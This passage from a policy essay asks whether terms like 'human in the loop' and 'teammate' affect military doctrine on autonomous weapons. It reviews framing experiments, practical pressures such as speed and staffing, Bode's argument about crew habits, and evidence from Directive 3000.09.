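The 2015 difference is statistically significant but small. Its effect size (Cohen's *w*) is 0.09, about half that of the first experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that one metaphor could divide people more than party politics does, but in their 2015 results party made the bigger difference. Patrols were the choice of 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the beast and virus readers.

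A German replication was also inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 students and graduates and found a difference in the expected direction. It was not statistically significant when they followed the original procedure, but became so when they excluded answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and used a one-tailed test.

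The metaphor probably has a small effect on some people under some conditions. In meta-analyses on other subjects, metaphors also made messages a little more persuasive on average, but the effect varied a great deal.

### From crime reports to weapons

These experiments tested students and members of the public, who spent a few minutes on an imaginary city and faced no consequences for their answers. Officers draft doctrine over months, with colleagues who object to particular words, so the effect of any one metaphor could easily disappear. But officers may also hear that "a human is in the loop" throughout their careers, and a short experiment can't measure the effect of that repetition.

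The experiment in which people chose a topic to investigate is the most relevant to the weaker claim about wording, because it measured what people would ask about. If its result carried over, a briefing that opened with "human in the loop" might lead officials to ask fewer questions about the software that finds the targets, and the phrase would matter less at the end of the briefing. But the experiment had only 178 participants, and they picked a topic from a list of four without going on to investigate it.

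Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, examined a question closer to military software, whether the name of an algorithmic decision-making system affects how people perceive and evaluate it. But a change in attitude may not change behavior. An analyst might think better of a targeting program because its makers call it "AI" and still check every target it suggests.

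Two experiments on military AI come closer to testing whether wording affects military decisions, but neither compared "in the loop" with "on the loop", or "teammate" with "tool". Horowitz and Kahn measured decisions, but their subjects were members of the general public, and they varied the source of the advice as well as its name. Lushenko studied the American military but measured trust in hypothetical systems.

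Terms like "human in the loop" are harder to test than the metaphors of crime as a beast or a virus because they also convey facts. Readers learn nothing new about Addison from being told that crime is a beast, but people who hear that a drone has a human in the loop learn that, under the common definition, it will not attack without approval. If they then support buying the drone, they may be responding sensibly to that fact rather than to the metaphor.

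To test whether wording alone changes officers' judgments, researchers could give three groups of officers the same description of a gun, including what it does if the operator does nothing and that the operator has ten seconds to act. One group would also read that the human is "on the loop", another that the human "supervises" the gun, and the third would get no label. The researchers could then count how many officers in each group asked for a test of whether ten seconds is long enough. Any difference between the groups would come from the wording.

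A similar experiment could test "teammate" against "tool". Two groups of pilots could fly with the same simulated wingman and receive the same facts about its sensors, but one group would hear it called a teammate and the other a tool. If the wingman sometimes mistook an airliner for a fighter, the researchers could compare how often each group stopped it. Groom and Nass in 2007, and Shneiderman more recently, argued that the word "teammate" would probably mislead people, but they did not base this on experiments of this kind.

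A survey could also describe the same weapon to different people as a "killer robot", an "autonomous weapon" or an "air-defence system" to test whether the label changes public support. The results would be relevant to campaigners but only indirectly to doctrine. Voters can influence a minister, but the officers who give a crew its orders know the weapon and have their own reasons for wanting it.

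Brugman, Burgers and Vis distinguish metaphors that appear in individual words from those that appear only in the underlying concept, in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*. Directive 3000.09 avoids loop terms, but its categories still depend on the operator's role in an attack. Abandoning loop terms, as DiNapoli proposes, could therefore do little to change how officials think about weapons.

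### Speed, jamming, staffing and habit

Armed forces also have reasons to change their doctrine that are unrelated to wording. Weapons that can attack without waiting for approval are more useful against fast missiles and when radio links are jammed. Cost matters too, since one operator can supervise many cheap drones but can't steer them all. Each force also expects its rivals to reason the same way.

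Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that sensors and satellites produce more data than people can review, and that some armed forces, including those of Britain and Japan, struggle to recruit and keep staff. These pressures will tempt understaffed headquarters to use software that ranks targets, whatever their manuals call the relationship between people and machines.

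These pressures could produce the same pattern we would see if wording changed policy. A general who already wants faster decisions will say that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop," and some years later people will approve fewer attacks. The phrase came first, but the general's wish for speed could have caused both the phrase and the change. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning metaphors at random, which nobody does with the terms generals use.

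The C-RAM and the naval Phalanx are nearly identical guns, but their procedures differ because the risk to bystanders and the time available are different on land and at sea. The labels follow from the procedures, which supports the practical explanation.

Bode offers another explanation, that norms (shared understandings of what is appropriate) emerge "from the bottom up" through the use of weapons. Air-defence crews, for example, may have only seconds to authorise an attack, which she thinks is too little time for any real assessment of the target. If no rule states how much checking is enough, whatever the crews can manage comes to seem normal. Officials who later write a policy start from this practice.

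Bode's argument about crews' habits tries to explain why people come to accept how little the crew of an autonomous weapon decides, whereas the argument about speed and jamming explains only why a force buys one. Her argument also implies that a new term would change little if crews kept working as before. Bode fears that the human in the loop will be "ornamental", and the human could be just as ornamental under a requirement for meaningful control if the crew still had only a few seconds to decide. However, her brief states the argument in a few lines and doesn't trace any one norm from a crew's habits to a written policy.

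The Directive may contain such a norm. It exempts some operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks from senior review, and ships and Patriot batteries already had such defences when the Pentagon issued it in 2012. The drafters probably had these weapons in mind, but the exemption also covers later weapons that fit the description, so wording based on existing practice can let new weapons avoid review.

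Bode also notes that American and British documents use the language of teaming but usually treat the machine as a tool that serves human goals. This language has evidently not led these forces to regard machines as equals. She still thinks the wording is worth correcting, and recommends that planners acknowledge in their documents that a human-machine team works differently from a person with separate equipment.

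### Tests on the official record

For weapons that a human supervises, the wording changed after the weapons did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wording drove doctrine. The US Navy had defences that could fire without approval in the 1980s, but the earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found dates from 2000. The phrase can't have caused the Navy to buy those weapons, though it may have made later ones easier to justify.

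The targeting doctrine of April 2026 seems a better case, though still an inconclusive one. It mentions "completely autonomous systems" that the joint force may need in the future, but Bode cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that Ukrainian forces were already using munitions that attacked without human approval in the final stage. The doctrine also gives reasons for the possible need, namely the speed of war and the progress of adversaries. If the Pentagon buys such weapons, these reasons will explain the purchase at least as well as the doctrine's wording does.

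Cases in which only the wording or only the practice changed are also helpful. After the losses of 2003, the US Army imposed a permission rule on Patriot crews that changed what the weapon could do but not its label. In the UN talks, the word "meaningful" was removed from the drafts, but the United States and Russia continued to oppose binding rules.

Comparing countries would be more informative. If two states had the same weapon and faced similar threats but described the human's role differently, any difference in their crews' behavior might come from the wording. The Patriot would suit this comparison because several countries operate it. Researchers would need each force's rules for opening fire and records of how often its crews declined to fire on a target. Little such information is public, as Bode and Watts found for loitering munitions. The official texts of the United States, Britain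 and China show that their wording differs, but not whether their crews act differently as a result.

The best evidence that wording matters is its effect on which systems senior officials must review. Targeting software such as Prometheus and FIRESTORM falls outside the Directive only because of how the Pentagon defines a weapon system. Under the broader definition that CSIS proposes, senior officials might have to review it. This supports the weaker claim, at least for defined terms in a binding rule, but not the strong one, because the officials who write the definition keep the authority to change it.

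Governments act as though such terms matter. The states that had "predictability" and "reliability" removed from the UN experts' report presumably expected these words to restrict them later, or at least to help their critics. But diplomats could be wrong about the effects of wording.

Evidence that wording affects purchases is weaker. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved the wording of a contract, but they disagreed about what the Pentagon could do with the software, and renaming those uses would not have settled it. Horowitz's complaint that false beliefs about the Directive discourage people from building permitted weapons is more relevant. If the belief that the Directive requires a human "in the loop" has this effect, then a phrase that does not appear in the Directive has stopped permitted projects.

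This would be strong evidence that a label can affect policy without any rule behind it, but it needs an actual case. Purchasing records could provide one if they showed that an office rejected a weapon for lacking a human in the loop when the Directive would have permitted it. The waiver notices Congress now receives can't provide such a case, because they concern weapons that somebody has already proposed.
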